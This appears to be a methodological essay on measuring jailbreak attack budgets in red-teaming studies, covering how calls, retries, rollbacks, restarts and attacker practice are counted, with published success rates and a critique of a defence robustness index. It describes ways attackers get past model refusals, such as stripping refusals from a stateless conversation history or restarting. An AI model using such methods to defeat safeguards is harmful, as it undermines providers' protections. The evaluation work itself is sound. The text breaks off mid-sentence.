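The paper is inconsistent about what the 7.9 covers. In the main text it includes calls to GPT-4o-mini, which repairs badly formatted replies, but in an appendix it covers only target calls. Judge calls, which are left out of every count in the table, would raise the count much more. When Kulshreshtha and colleagues add them for SLIP, the total rises to about 41 calls per success with one judge and 104 with the panel of three that they used. SLIP also reuses one preparatory reply from the target for every goal, which adds almost nothing to the average over 520 goals but adds a full call for an attacker with only one goal.

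*Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) uses another measure, "LLM calls per successful attack", and reports a value near 1.0 for its own method on most targets outside the Claude series. The name alone does not show which models' calls are counted.

### The TEMPEST replication

*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) gives the most detailed breakdown of calls. TEMPEST is an attack that runs several conversations with the target in parallel, extends the promising ones and drops the rest. Young used it against ten models, with the same 100 goals for each, and stopped work on a goal once an evaluator model gave a reply the maximum score for harm. The study made 97,501 calls in total, with 35,085 to the attacker model, 31,208 to the targets and 31,208 to the evaluator, which scored each target reply once. The abstract's figure of over 97,000 queries is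 therefore about three times the number of target calls.

| Target | Goals reached | Stored replies | Target calls | Attacker calls | All calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 100 | 115 | 663 | 893 |
| Gemma3 12B | 100% | 111 | 306 | 780 | 1,392 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99% | 164 | 715 | 1,189 | 2,619 |
| Kimi K2 | 97% | 156 | 1,269 | 1,632 | 4,170 |
| GLM-4.6 | 99% | 242 | 2,409 | 2,806 | 7,624 |
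| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% | 1,721 | 2,804 | 3,050 | 8,658 |
| Cogito 2.1 | 96% | 363 | 3,318 | 3,689 | 10,325 |
| MiniMax M2 | 55% | 2,266 | 4,260 | 4,543 | 13,063 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 73% | 1,140 | 7,974 | 8,353 | 24,301 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78% | 984 | 8,038 | 8,380 | 24,456 |

The stored transcripts contain 14,494 messages, half of them from the attacker. The other 7,247 are the target's replies, which account for 23% of the 31,208 target calls. Counting calls from the transcripts would therefore miss more than three quarters of them, and about nine tenths for GLM-4.6. Young's description of the stored messages as the final successful paths cannot be quite right, because MiniMax M2 averages 22.7 stored turns per goal and the test allowed only five turns per conversation.

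Young reports that highly vulnerable models took fewer than 1,400 calls per 100 goals, while resistant ones took over 24,000. Only two models fall in each range. The other four models on which the attack succeeded for at least 96% of goals took between 2,619 and 10,325 calls. Kimi K2 Thinking had the lowest success rate, yet it took fewer calls than Cogito 2.1, where the attack succeeded for 96% of goals. Ranking the models' robustness by success rate would therefore give a different order from ranking it by number of calls.

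Which calls are counted also affects how much the targets differ. Between the target that required the fewest calls and the one that required the most, total calls rise 27-fold, the figure Young gives, but target calls rise 70-fold. The ratio for total calls is smaller because the attack makes several hundred attacker calls even against a target that complies immediately. Against Mistral Large 3, the attack used more than six attacker calls per goal but sent the target only about one message, probably because TEMPEST prepares several opening messages for each goal and stops when the first one works.

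A reader also could not work out the number of calls from the stated limits. GPT-OSS 20B received an average of 80 target calls per goal, although the limits of six branches and five turns per branch suggest a maximum of 30. The published settings allow twelve active branches and a branching factor of six. If each active branch can produce six continuations, one further turn could take 72 calls.

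These figures also complicate a comparison in *Break Me If You Can*, which says SLIP uses about a fifth of the 40 to 50 queries that the original TEMPEST paper reported on GPT-4. Across Young's ten targets, TEMPEST averaged 31 target calls per goal, or 98 calls of all kinds, and the averages for individual targets ranged from about 1 to 80 target calls.

### Attempts to match the calls

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives every technique within a subcategory the same number of target calls, following Chouldechova and colleagues' rule that attacks should be compared only at equal budgets. Its reasons are that calls cost money and that repeated suspicious calls may alert the provider. Each attack keeps its original budget when the paper tests defences. Because the paper requires equal budgets only within a subcategory, it does not guarantee a fair comparison between subcategories.

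Matching single-turn attacks with conversations is harder because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, most multi-turn attacks come with their own budget and retry rule. *Not All Turns Matter* aims only for a "roughly comparable" number of target calls. PAIR's five calls match a five-turn conversation closely, but the other matches are looser:

- Crescendo gets five turns and one rollback, so it can make a sixth call.
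- MUSE-A, another multi-turn attack, searches a tree of possible conversations, so its turn limit does not fix its number of calls.
- Jailbreak-R1, a trained single-turn attacker, runs as released, with no adjustment.

The attacker models differ too. PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, a single-turn attack that collects and reuses strategies, run on a small Qwen model, while the four multi-turn attacks that need no training use GPT-4o to write or plan their messages. This favours the multi-turn attacks, yet AutoDAN-Turbo has an average success rate of 40.9% over three targets and three lists of goals, compared with 38.4% for X-Teaming, the best of the four.

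That average combines targets on which the two methods rank differently. On gpt-oss-20b, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeds on only 2.5% to 5.5% of goals, depending on the list, while X-Teaming succeeds on 32% to 37%. AutoDAN-Turbo makes up the difference on the two weaker targets. With calls roughly equal, conversations appear to have a real advantage against gpt-oss-20b but no general one. The inexact matching of calls could explain a gap of two or three points in the average, but it is unlikely to explain the gap of about 30 points on gpt-oss-20b.

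The paper's own multi-turn attacker does much better, averaging up to 87.1%, but it has already used many calls in training. Standard training runs for 130 steps of 32 conversations each. At the reported average of 3.16 target calls per conversation, training against gpt-oss-20b takes about 13,000 calls to that model, none of which count towards the five-turn limit in the test. Whether they should count depends on where the attacker makes them. Another version succeeded on 75% of HarmBench goals against GPT-4o with one conversation each. It had trained only on gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.1 8B, which anyone can run privately, so GPT-4o's provider would have seen only the test calls.

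### Cisco's comparison

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco report, is one of the largest published comparisons of single-turn and multi-turn attack success on commercial models. Conley and Chang sent 2,006 single-turn prompts to each of 15 models and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks across them, about 466 per model. A single-turn prompt uses one call to the target model, while a multi-turn attack normally uses several. The report does not give the number of calls per multi-turn attack, and the two tests do not have equal call budgets.

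Conley and Chang's terms also make the number hard to reconstruct. They count about 4.8 attacks per conversation, whereas most papers would treat a conversation as one attack or part of one. They analyse five attack strategies, so a "conversation" may be a goal on which they tried each strategy in turn, but they do not explain this.

The last column of the table shows how many independent single messages would produce the multi-turn rate if all goals were equally hard.

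| Target | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success | Single messages needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | 10.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | 6.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% | 5.1 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | fewer than 1 |

For most of these models, five to seven tries would be enough to produce the gap, which is within the length of an ordinary multi-turn attack. Ten tries could produce GPT-5.4's ninefold increase. Uneven difficulty would raise the number of tries needed in every case, so the calculation shows only that the published rates cannot rule out repetition, not that repetition explains the gaps.

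On all three Amazon Nova models, multi-turn success was 26 to 35 points lower than single-turn success. Extra calls cannot cause this drop, because an attacker with several calls could send the successful single-turn prompt first. The two tests must therefore also differ in their goals, prompts or scoring, and those differences could have widened the gaps on the other models too.

The comparison is still good evidence that a low single-turn score does not guarantee a low score under Cisco's multi-turn test. Comparing models within the multi-turn test is more informative than comparing scores between the two tests. For example, turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut the multi-turn attack success rate from 88.30% to 43.47% under the same procedure. Conley and Chang call their design comparative rather than causal. To measure the effect of conversation, they would need to use the same goals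 in both tests and give the single-turn attacker as many calls as the multi-turn one.

The same caution applies to *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), Cisco's earlier study of eight open-weight models. Cisco summarises its result as multi-turn success rates 2 to 10 times the single-turn rates. When a single message rarely works, an attacker who sends ten independent messages succeeds almost ten times as often as one who sends a single message, so a ratio of that size is hard to interpret without knowing the number of calls behind each rate.

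## Retries, rollbacks and restarts after a refusal

The number of calls in a multi-turn attack depends largely on what the attacker does after the target refuses. The attacker can continue with the refusal still in the conversation, roll back, restart or stop. These choices use up different budget units, so the same cap can restrict one attack and barely affect another.

### What each choice costs

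If the target refuses the message at turn t, the attacker has still used that call. The table shows what it takes to get another reply at turn t or later in a conversation.

| Choice | Further target calls | Turns in the latest transcript | New conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 1 | t + 1 | 0 |
| Roll back one exchange | 1 | t | 0 |
| Restart | t | t | 1 |
| Stop | 0 | t | 0 |

With a cap of 10 calls and a refusal at turn 5, the attacker has five calls left, enough for five new versions of the refused message, five more turns after the refusal, or one new five-turn conversation. If the only cap were five turns per conversation, the attacker could not continue the conversation but could roll back or restart any number of times. In the invented log, most of the calls missing from the winning transcript came from rollbacks and a restart.

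An attacker can also roll back more than one exchange. If the attacker keeps the first f exchanges, getting another reply at turn t takes t − f calls. Deleting one exchange means f = t − 1, and deleting all of them means f = 0, which takes as many calls as a restart. A target that sees only the current history cannot distinguish a complete rollback from a new conversation. Zhang and colleagues define a restart as a rollback to the first turn or another earlier one. A rule against restarts therefore has little effect unless it also limits how far the attacker may roll back.

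### Who holds the history

Rollback takes little effort because in many systems the attacker's own software stores the conversation. Developers reach commercial models through an application programming interface (API), which accepts requests from other software. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the standard interface to the Claude models as stateless, which means developers send the full history with every call and may include replies that Claude never wrote.

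Ordinary software also removes refusals from the history. Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase the refused message, or to clear the history, after a safety classifier (a separate filter) stops a reply, because continuing without a reset will bring more refusals and waste calls. A test that forbade rollbacks and restarts would deny the attacker options that Anthropic recommends to its customers.

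A rollback adds no turns or conversations to the count, but it still uses a call, which may or may not cost money. In a few categories, including biology, Anthropic charges for requests that its classifiers block before any output, to disrupt coordinated attacks. It does not charge for such blocks in other categories, so a refused call can count fully against a call budget without adding to the bill.

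Some providers store the conversation history themselves. OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* contrasts an older interface, where developers manage the conversation, with a newer one that lets a request point to an earlier response and build on it. Routeway, a vendor whose interface has the same design, notes that several requests can point to the same earlier response, which splits the conversation into branches. An attacker can therefore still roll back by pointing to the last response before the refusal, and the target then sees no sign of the refusal. However, the provider may keep the abandoned branch. OpenAI stores responses for 30 days by default, although developers can turn this off.

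Attackers lose the ability to roll back only if the product offers no way to edit or branch the conversation history. They must then continue the conversation or restart it. After a refusal at turn 5, retrying that turn without the refusal in the history takes five calls instead of one.

Restarts become less useful if a chat product carries notes from old conversations into new ones, because the first attempt may change how the target responds to the second. A provider that links sessions by account may also count refusals across them as signs of an attack, even if the target never sees the earlier sessions. A clean start would then require a new account each time, and the number of accounts could become the main limit on the attack. Rollbacks and restarts are therefore about as easy as they can be in tests through a stateless API, and the same attack with the same number of calls may do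 worse against a product with memory.

After a refusal, a tester can also change the target. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* advises developers to retry a refused request on another Claude model, which will usually answer it. In a security test, an answer from the second model does not count as a success against the first. A tester who leaves automatic switching on has to record which model produced each reply, or the success rate will combine results from two targets.

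### Five attacks under a common limit

Zhang and colleagues measured how much five attacks depend on retries, restarts and extra calls, using 159 HarmBench goals and four targets. An interaction is a call to the target, and a retry replaces the message at the current turn. They ran each attack once with settings based on the paper that introduced it, with up to 50 interactions per goal, and once under a common limit of 10 interactions, three retries per turn and no restarts. Both versions allowed five turns per conversation.

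| Attack | Original settings | Common limit |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | up to 10 retries per turn | up to 3 retries per turn |
| Chain of Attack | best of 3 planned conversations, up to 5 rewrites per retry | 1 planned conversation, up to 3 rewrites |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 3 planned conversations merged into one, up to 10 tries at the opening | 1 planned conversation, up to 2 tries |
| ActorBreaker | 5 plans, with a restart for each new plan | 1 plan |
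| X-Teaming | 10 plans, with a restart for each new plan, up to 3 retries per turn | 1 plan, up to 3 retries per turn |

The next table gives the success rate in percent under the original settings and under the common limit. Each attack used its own judge.

| Target | Crescendo | Chain of Attack | ActorBreaker | Foot-in-the-Door | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.2 → 79.3 | 92.5 → 80.5 | 64.8 → 30.8 | 86.8 → 79.3 | 87.9 → 71.7 |
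| GPT-5 | 24.1 → 24.8 | 81.1 → 45.9 | 35.2 → 15.1 | 71.1 → 65.4 | 56.6 → 31.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 72.3 → 73.0 | 97.5 → 84.3 | 59.8 → 23.9 | 92.5 → 92.5 | 89.9 → 69.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 61.0 → 57.9 | 83.7 → 62.9 | 52.2 → 25.2 | 93.1 → 88.7 | 76.6 → 45.3 |

ActorBreaker lost more than half of its successes on every target. On GPT-5, Chain of Attack fell from 81.1% to 45.9% and lost first place to Foot-in-the-Door. X-Teaming fell from 56.6% to 31.8%. Crescendo rose slightly, from 24.1% to 24.8%, which put it ahead of ActorBreaker.

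Crescendo's five-point rise on GPT-4o looks odd, since a smaller budget gives an attacker no new options. It could be chance, or it could come from the lower retry limit, which makes the attack move on to the next turn sooner instead of rewriting a message that keeps failing.

The cap of 10 may not cover every call to the target. Chain of Attack also asks the target for a reply without the conversation history, to see how much the history helps. Foot-in-the-Door checks for refusals by contacting the target outside the framework, and Zhang and colleagues removed that check from a later experiment for fairness. If these extra calls were not counted in the main comparison, both attacks had a larger budget than the others.

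### The ranking with stricter judging

The attacks also differ in how easily their own judges accept a reply. Zhang and colleagues therefore rescored the results, counting a goal as reached only if three judges agreed. On GPT-5 with the original settings, this cut the success rate of Chain of Attack from 81.1% to 20.8% and that of Foot-in-the-Door from 71.1% to 12.0%, while Crescendo's fell only from 24.1% to 19.0%. The table shows the three-judge results under the original settings and under the common limit.

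| Target | Crescendo | Chain of Attack | ActorBreaker | Foot-in-the-Door | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.8 → 67.3 | 49.1 → 44.7 | 43.4 → 19.5 | 17.6 → 17.6 | 72.6 → 59.8 |
| GPT-5 | 19.0 → 18.3 | 20.8 → 11.3 | 25.8 → 10.7 | 12.0 → 7.6 | 37.7 → 25.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 64.8 → 63.5 | 44.0 → 40.3 | 37.1 → 17.6 | 23.3 → 28.9 | 79.3 → 59.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.8 → 45.9 | 41.5 → 34.6 | 29.6 → 18.9 | 25.2 → 22.6 | 59.5 → 39.0 |

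Since the judging is now the same throughout, this comparison is the fairest test of the budget's effect. With the original settings, X-Teaming is the strongest attack on all four targets. Under the common limit, Crescendo is the strongest on three of them, and X-Teaming leads only on GPT-5. Both rankings are valid, because X-Teaming suits an attacker who can make many calls and restarts, while Crescendo suits one with a tighter limit.

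The stricter scoring is probably a little unfair to Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door. An attack stops when its own judge accepts a reply, so a lenient judge can end a run on a weak answer with most of the budget unused. With a stricter judge, the attack would have continued and might have got a better answer.

### How much of the difference comes from restarts

The comparison cannot show how much restarts matter on their own, because the common limit changes several things at once. Crescendo loses retries and calls, ActorBreaker loses restarts and calls, and Chain of Attack loses calls, planned conversations and rewrites. To isolate the effect of restarts, a tester would have to change only the rule on restarts.

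Another experiment in the same paper comes close for X-Teaming. Zhang and colleagues ran it with one plan, no restarts, three retries per turn and a cap of 20 interactions. Five turns with four tries each make 20 calls, so the cap could not cut a conversation short. The table shows these results beside the earlier ones, all scored with X-Teaming's own type of judge.

| Target | 10 calls, no restarts | 20 calls, no restarts | 50 calls, up to 10 plans |
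|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.7% | 81.8% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5 | 31.8% | 32.7% | 56.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 69.2% | 74.2% | 89.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 45.3% | 47.8% | 76.6% |

On GPT-5, doubling the calls within a single conversation added about one point, and allowing restarts added another 24. Llama-3-8B shows the same pattern. On GPT-4o, the extra calls within the conversation helped more than the restarts. These are separate runs, and Crescendo's results differ by up to 4.5 points between the same two no-restart settings, so the smaller gaps may be noise. The gains from restarts on GPT-5 and the two Llama models are too large to be noise.

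The last column also overstates how many restarts the attack could make. A failed conversation takes between 5 and 20 calls, so 50 calls are enough for ten failed conversations only if the attack never retries a message. If it uses every retry, the calls run out during the third conversation. On a resistant target, the attack may seldom have reached the limit of "ten plans".

### Repeating one plan or working through a list

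X-Teaming starts each new conversation with a different plan, while Crescendo always follows the same general one. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the different plans are necessary. They ran both methods of writing messages under the same rules for retrying and moving on, up to 15 times per goal, and dropped each goal once an attack had reached it. Crescendo's messages varied only because the attacker model chose its words with more randomness.

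Crescendo reached a high success rate within the first few runs, while X-Teaming climbed more slowly to a similar level. X-Teaming's distinct plans mostly affected how conversations began. On GPT-4o, the average similarity in meaning between opening messages from different runs was 0.81 for Crescendo and 0.77 for X-Teaming. Averaged over all turns, the scores were 0.82 and 0.81.

The experiment shows that repeated runs of one plan can rival a list of plans. It doesn't show that variety is useless, because the two attacks also write their messages differently, and Crescendo's way of writing them was stronger in a separate test. A clearer test would use the same writing method throughout, with one plan in some runs and a list of plans in others.

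Counting strategies is a poor substitute for counting conversations when measuring an attacker's budget, because an attack with "one strategy" may have used it fifteen times.

### What the attacker keeps after a restart

A restart wipes the conversation from the target's view, but the attacker can remember all of it. The attempts are then no longer independent. If pⱼ is the chance that conversation j succeeds when all earlier ones have failed, the chance of success within k conversations is

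1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ).

Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of success in the first conversation and, if that fails, a 40% chance in the second because of what they learned. The chance of success within two conversations is 52%. A tester who measured only first attempts and assumed independence would predict 36%. Estimating success within k attempts from a random selection of n also fails, because it mixes practised attempts with unpractised ones.

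The success rate per attempt may fall even while the attacker learns, because easy goals drop out after the first attempt. A tester can separate the two effects by running the same attack on the same goals with the attacker's memory erased at each restart.

*ATTCK-R* (Rahman, Rohde and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that learns from failed trials. Each trial lasts up to eight turns. After a failed trial, the attacker model reviews the conversation, picks the turn where things went wrong and writes a new plan. The paper allows at most three "retries", but in its pseudocode the first trial is one of the three, so the limit is 24 target calls per goal. In Zhang and colleagues' test, three retries meant up to three extra calls at a single turn.

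It is also unclear whether a new trial is a rollback or a restart. In the main text, the attack resumes from the chosen turn, but in the pseudocode, each trial begins with an empty history. If the chosen turn is turn 5, a restart needs extra calls to rebuild the first four turns.

In one example from the paper, the first trial ran for eight turns without any violation and the second succeeded on its second turn. The successful transcript has two turns, but the attack took 10 target calls. Rahman and colleagues present this as an example of a failed trial improving the start of the next. A single example could be luck, so their comparison of components is better evidence. Adding this kind of recovery to GALA, an older attack that starts from scratch after each failure, gave the most successes per hour of any version they tested. Adding a memory of past tactics raised the success rate more.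 The complete attack succeeded on 70.6% of goals on average, compared with 60.8% for GALA, but used more tokens.

### Practice on earlier goals

That memory also carries over from one goal to the next. It began with 12 tactics from pilot experiments, and the attack added to it while working through the list of goals. By the hundredth goal, the memory could include lessons from up to 99 earlier goals and 2,376 target calls, while the stated budget for that goal was still 24 calls. An attacker with only one goal would not have this advantage.

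The pilot experiments also seem to have supplied much of what the attack used. Rahman and colleagues list the eight tactics that appeared most often in the final memories, and six of them were present from the start. The budget for each goal excludes the calls made in the pilots. Rahman and colleagues have since released the collected tactics for research, so a later user could use them without making those calls.

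*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (October 2026) shows how much such practice can help. It allows five attempts at each of 100 goals, using a different one of 30 existing attacks each time. The methods it compares differ only in how they choose which attacks to try first. One uses each attack's success rate on 50 other requests, measured beforehand. Another starts with no record and learns from the results on earlier goals in the test. The table gives the results for GPT-5.2.

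| Information used to order the attacks | Success within 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, random order | 5% | 10% | 19% |
| Results on earlier goals in the test | 40% | 59% | 64% |
| Success rates on 50 other requests | 36% | 69% | 77% |
| Both | 43.2% | 69.2% | 77.6% |

All four rows have the same target, attacks and budget per goal, but the success rate within five attempts ranges from 19% to almost 78%, depending on what the attacker already knows. The gap is smaller on weaker targets. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, trying the attacks in random order reached 83% within five attempts, compared with 99% when they were ordered by earlier success rates.

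The practice itself was large. If the study ran each of the 30 attacks once on each of the 50 requests, it made 1,500 attempts before the test began. With the order based on that record, the test then took an average of 2.6 attempts per goal, or 260 in all. More generally, if practice takes F attempts and the attacker has n goals that take an average of a attempts each, the full cost per goal is

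F/n + a.

With practice included, an attacker with 100 goals makes 17.6 attempts per goal instead of 2.6. With that many attempts, an attacker with no record could try more than half of the 30 attacks on every goal. For 10,000 goals, the figure falls to 2.75 attempts per goal, so practice adds very little. Learning during the test takes far fewer extra attempts, because those attempts also count towards the goals.

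Practice becomes less useful when conditions change. When the study added Llama Guard, a filter for harmful content, success within five attempts using the old record fell from 77% to 19%. The attack that had ranked first dropped out of the top ten, and the one in seventh place became the best. Much of the fall came from the filter working as intended, but some came from trying the wrong attacks. A method that also used a language model's advice and the results on earlier goals reached 34.6%.

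Practice mattered less in another comparison. In *Diagnose Before You Refine*, Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026) allowed several attacks 10 target calls per request. One of them, AutoDAN-Turbo, started with 55 strategies collected from 150 other requests against Llama 2 7B, and the calls used to collect them did not count towards the 10. On five open models and 100 AdvBench requests, it succeeded 59.6% of the time on average, compared with 58.8% for PAIR, which had no such library. The uncounted practice gave AutoDAN-Turbo no clear lead, perhaps because the strategies came from an older and different target.

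When an attacker learns during the test, the order of the goals can also affect the result. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* repeated its tests with the goals in five orders. For the method that combined earlier success rates with results from the test, success within five attempts varied by 2 to 8 percentage points, depending on the target and its defences. Adding a language model's advice cut the variation to 2 points or less. A tester who runs a learning attacker through the goals only once cannot measure this variation, and a small difference between two targets may come from the order.

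## Cost per success when runs stop at a limit

Testers often summarize an attacker's effort as an average, such as attempts per success. But some goals are usually still unreached when a run reaches its limit, and nobody knows how much more effort those would have taken. The average therefore depends on the limit and on how the tester counts the unreached goals, as well as on the attack and the target.

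### What a stopped run shows

Suppose a tester allows 10 attempts at a goal and all of them fail. The first success might have come on attempt 11, on attempt 5,000, or never. Statisticians call this a censored observation. Medical trials produce them too, when patients are still alive at the end of the trial and researchers know only their minimum survival time. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) uses T for the number of interactions an AI agent needs to complete a task and C for the number after which the tester stops it. A run that ends without success shows only that T > C.

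Some figures in *TRACE* show how censoring affects an average. *TRACE* trains small models to assess the whole conversation before each reply, and tests this defence on 120 goals. One test uses the single-turn attack AutoDAN-Turbo, with up to 10 attempts per goal.

| Target | Success within 3 attempts | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% | 81.7% | 90.8% | 3.5 |
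| Llama-3.1-8B, defended | 11.7% | 21.7% | 38.3% | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.3% | 80.8% | 95.8% | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, defended | 5.8% | 10.0% | 16.7% | 9.2 |

The average for the defended Qwen3-8B is 9.2 attempts, close to the cap of 10, because the attack failed on 83.3% of the goals and each failure counts as 10 attempts. If the cap had been 100 and the extra attempts had all failed, the average would have been about 84. The 9.2 is therefore only a lower bound on the average number of attempts the attack needs. Leaving out the failed goals would be worse, because the averages would then be about five attempts with the defence and three without it. That small difference would understate the effect of a defence that cut the attack's success rate from 95.8% to 16.7%.

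He and colleagues also count a failed goal at the full cap when they report average target calls. They omit this average for attacks that work through a fixed list of templates shorter than the cap. Such an attack stops early when it fails, so its failures would make the average misleadingly low.

The share of successes that an iteration cap misses varies between attacks and between targets. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (2025) ran PAIR against Llama 2 7B for 15 iterations instead of the usual three. A cap of three would have missed two of PAIR's successes, or 11%. For the paper's own attack, the same cap would have missed 37% of successes on the same model and 57% on a version of Llama 3 8B with stronger safety training.

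### Dividing the budget by the successes

Cost per success includes the effort spent on failed goals. It is the average budget used per goal divided by the attack success rate:

cost per success = average budget / ASR.

The number of goals cancels out, so this is the same as the total budget divided by the number of goals reached.

In the simplest case, a cap on attempts does not change the cost per success. If every attempt at every goal succeeds with probability p and the attack stops at its first success, the average number of attempts per goal under a cap of K is (1 − (1 − p)ᴷ)/p, and the success rate is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Dividing the first by the second gives 1/p attempts per success for any K.

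That result depends on all goals being equally hard, which they rarely are. The table compares two invented targets. Each attempt on the mixed target succeeds with probability 0.5 for half the goals and never succeeds for the others. Each attempt on the uniform target succeeds with probability 0.125 for every goal.

| Cap | Mixed: average attempts | Mixed: success | Mixed: cost per success | Uniform: success | Uniform: cost per success |
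|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 25% | 4.0 | 12.5% | 8.0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 44% | 5.4 | 33% | 8.0 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 50% | 12.0 | 74% | 8.0 |
| 100 | 51.0 | 50% | 102.0 | over 99.9% | 8.0 |

The mixed target looks easier to break with a cap of 3, at 5.4 attempts per success compared with 8 for the other target, but harder with a cap of 10, even though neither target has changed. On the mixed target, almost every attempt after the first few goes to a goal that the attack can never reach, so raising the cap adds many attempts but few successes.

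Cost per success applies to an attacker who tries each goal up to the cap before moving on and does not care which goals succeed. On the mixed target, that attacker would do best by trying every goal once, which takes four attempts per success. An attacker who wants one particular goal will either reach it in about two attempts or never reach it, and none of the averages in the table describes that case.

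*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a different measure, a success rate discounted for the number of steps the attack took. If late successes count for little, a cap that hides them distorts the measure less. The disadvantage is that the ranking of attacks could depend on how steep a discount the evaluator chooses.

### The Defense Robustness Index

*TRACE* builds on cost per success to measure how much a defence raises the attacker's effort. Its Defense Robustness Index (DRI) is

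DRI = (cost per success with the defence) / (cost per success without it).

An undefended target has an index of 1. The paper measures each attack's budget in the attack's "native" unit, which is turns for X-Teaming and Crescendo. It counts attempts for ActorAttack and Foot-in-the-Door, because an attempt takes roughly the same number of turns whether or not it succeeds. It counts iterations for Chain of Attack and AMA, which search by repeatedly refining an attack, and reformulations for ICON, which places the harmful request inside an authoritative-looking document.

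The index is the product of two ratios, the fall in the success rate and the rise in budget used per goal. The table shows each ratio for the defended Llama-3.1-8B. The fall is calculated from the published success rates, and the rise is the index divided by the fall.

| Attack | Unit | Success, undefended → defended | Fall in success | Rise in spending | DRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | turns | 90.8% → 20.8% | 4.4-fold | 1.5-fold | 6.4 |
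| Crescendo | turns | 74.2% → 14.2% | 5.2-fold | none | 5.2 |
| ActorAttack | attempts | 45.0% → 4.2% | 10.7-fold | 1.1-fold | 11.9 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | attempts | 80.8% → 20.0% | 4.0-fold | 1.6-fold | 6.5 |
| Chain of Attack | iterations | 98.3% → 21.7% | 4.5-fold | 2.5-fold | 11.5 |
| AMA | iterations | 48.3% → 19.2% | 2.5-fold | 1.2-fold | 3.1 |
| ICON | reformulations | 86.7% → 1.7% | 51-fold | 2.4-fold | 121.9 |

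For most of the attacks, the index mainly reflects the fall in the success rate. For Crescendo, it adds no information beyond the success rate, because the attack used about as many turns per goal with the defence as without it.

ICON's index is about 122, but the attack did only about 2.4 times as much work per goal on the defended model as on the undefended one. It could not have done much more, because it stops after six reformulations and averaged about 2.5 on the undefended model. The rest of the index comes from the success rate of 1.7%, which is two of 120 goals. With one more success the index would have been about 81, and with one fewer about 244. The usual 95% confidence interval for two successes in 120 runs from about 0.2% to 5.9%, which corresponds to an index from about 1,000 down to 35. The defence clearly works against ICON, but the data do not support a figure as precise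 as 121.9.

The index also depends on the cap. If ICON had been allowed 12 reformulations and the extra six had produced no successes on either model, the index would have risen to about 185, because ICON would have used the extra reformulations on nearly all the defended goals but on only about one in seven of the undefended ones.

One other ICON result conflicts with the stated maximum of six reformulations per goal. For a competing defence called NBF, the paper reports an index of 31.3 and a success rate of 7.5%, which together imply an average of about 6.8 reformulations per goal.

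An index based on success rates also grows without limit as successes become rare. In one experiment, the researchers trained a version of the defence with a simpler reward and without examples of sensitive but harmless requests. X-Teaming then succeeded on only 0.8% of the goals (one in 120). The lower success rate alone would give that version an index of about 109, compared with 6.4 for the standard one. But it also refused 36.7% of the prompts in a collection of harmless requests, while the standard version refused 7.0%. With no successes, the index is undefined, and the tester can give only a minimum cost per success. If ICON had failed on all 120 goals, it would have used 720 reformulations, and the minimum would be about 240 reformulations per success at the 95% confidence level.

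#### Why the values for different attacks cannot be ranked

An index of 11.9 in attempts is not comparable with one of 11.5 in iterations, even though dividing one cost by another cancels the unit. A defence that doubles the turns per attempt, with the same number of attempts and successes, doubles an index in turns but leaves an index in attempts unchanged. The units also vary within a single attack. ICON's six reformulations consist of two opening attacks of three turns each and four retries of different kinds.

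The caps also limit how far the number of attempts per goal can rise. ActorAttack gets at most three attempts, so if it usually succeeds on the first, that number can at most triple. It can rise further for an attack with a higher cap.

Finally, the index compares each attack only with its own cost on the undefended model. ActorAttack and Chain of Attack have almost the same index, but with the defence in place Chain of Attack reaches 21.7% of the goals and ActorAttack reaches 4.2%. An attacker would choose the lowest-cost attack that still works, and the ratios do not identify it. Comparing defences against a single attack is sounder, because the unit and cap stay the same. Against Crescendo, for example, a defence called STAIR has an index of 8.1, compared with 5.2 for the paper's own defence, although STAIR also refuses many more harmless requests.

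#### Runs that continue after a success

For X-Teaming and Crescendo, the researchers ran all three attempts at every goal, even if the first succeeded, and counted the turns in all three. If X-Teaming succeeds on the fourth turn of its first conversation and then fails in two conversations of seven turns each, the budget for that goal is 18 turns, although an attacker who stopped at the first success would have used four.

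The extra turns affect weak targets more than strong ones. If each attempt succeeds half the time, an attacker who stops at the first success needs two attempts per success, while one who always runs all three attempts needs 3/0.875, or about 3.4. If each attempt succeeds 5% of the time, the figures are 20 and 21. A defence that cut the chance of success from 50% to 5% would have an index of 10 with early stopping and about 6 without it. Without early stopping, the index understates the defence because most of the wasted attempts occur on the weak target.

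Running every attempt gives the tester more data on how often a single attempt succeeds. A tester who records the order of the attempts can still calculate the cost to the first success by ignoring the attempts after it.

### The chance of success at each step

Time-to-event methods, also known as survival analysis, avoid reducing a censored test to one average. They start from the hazard, which is the chance of success at step t for goals that the attack has not yet reached:

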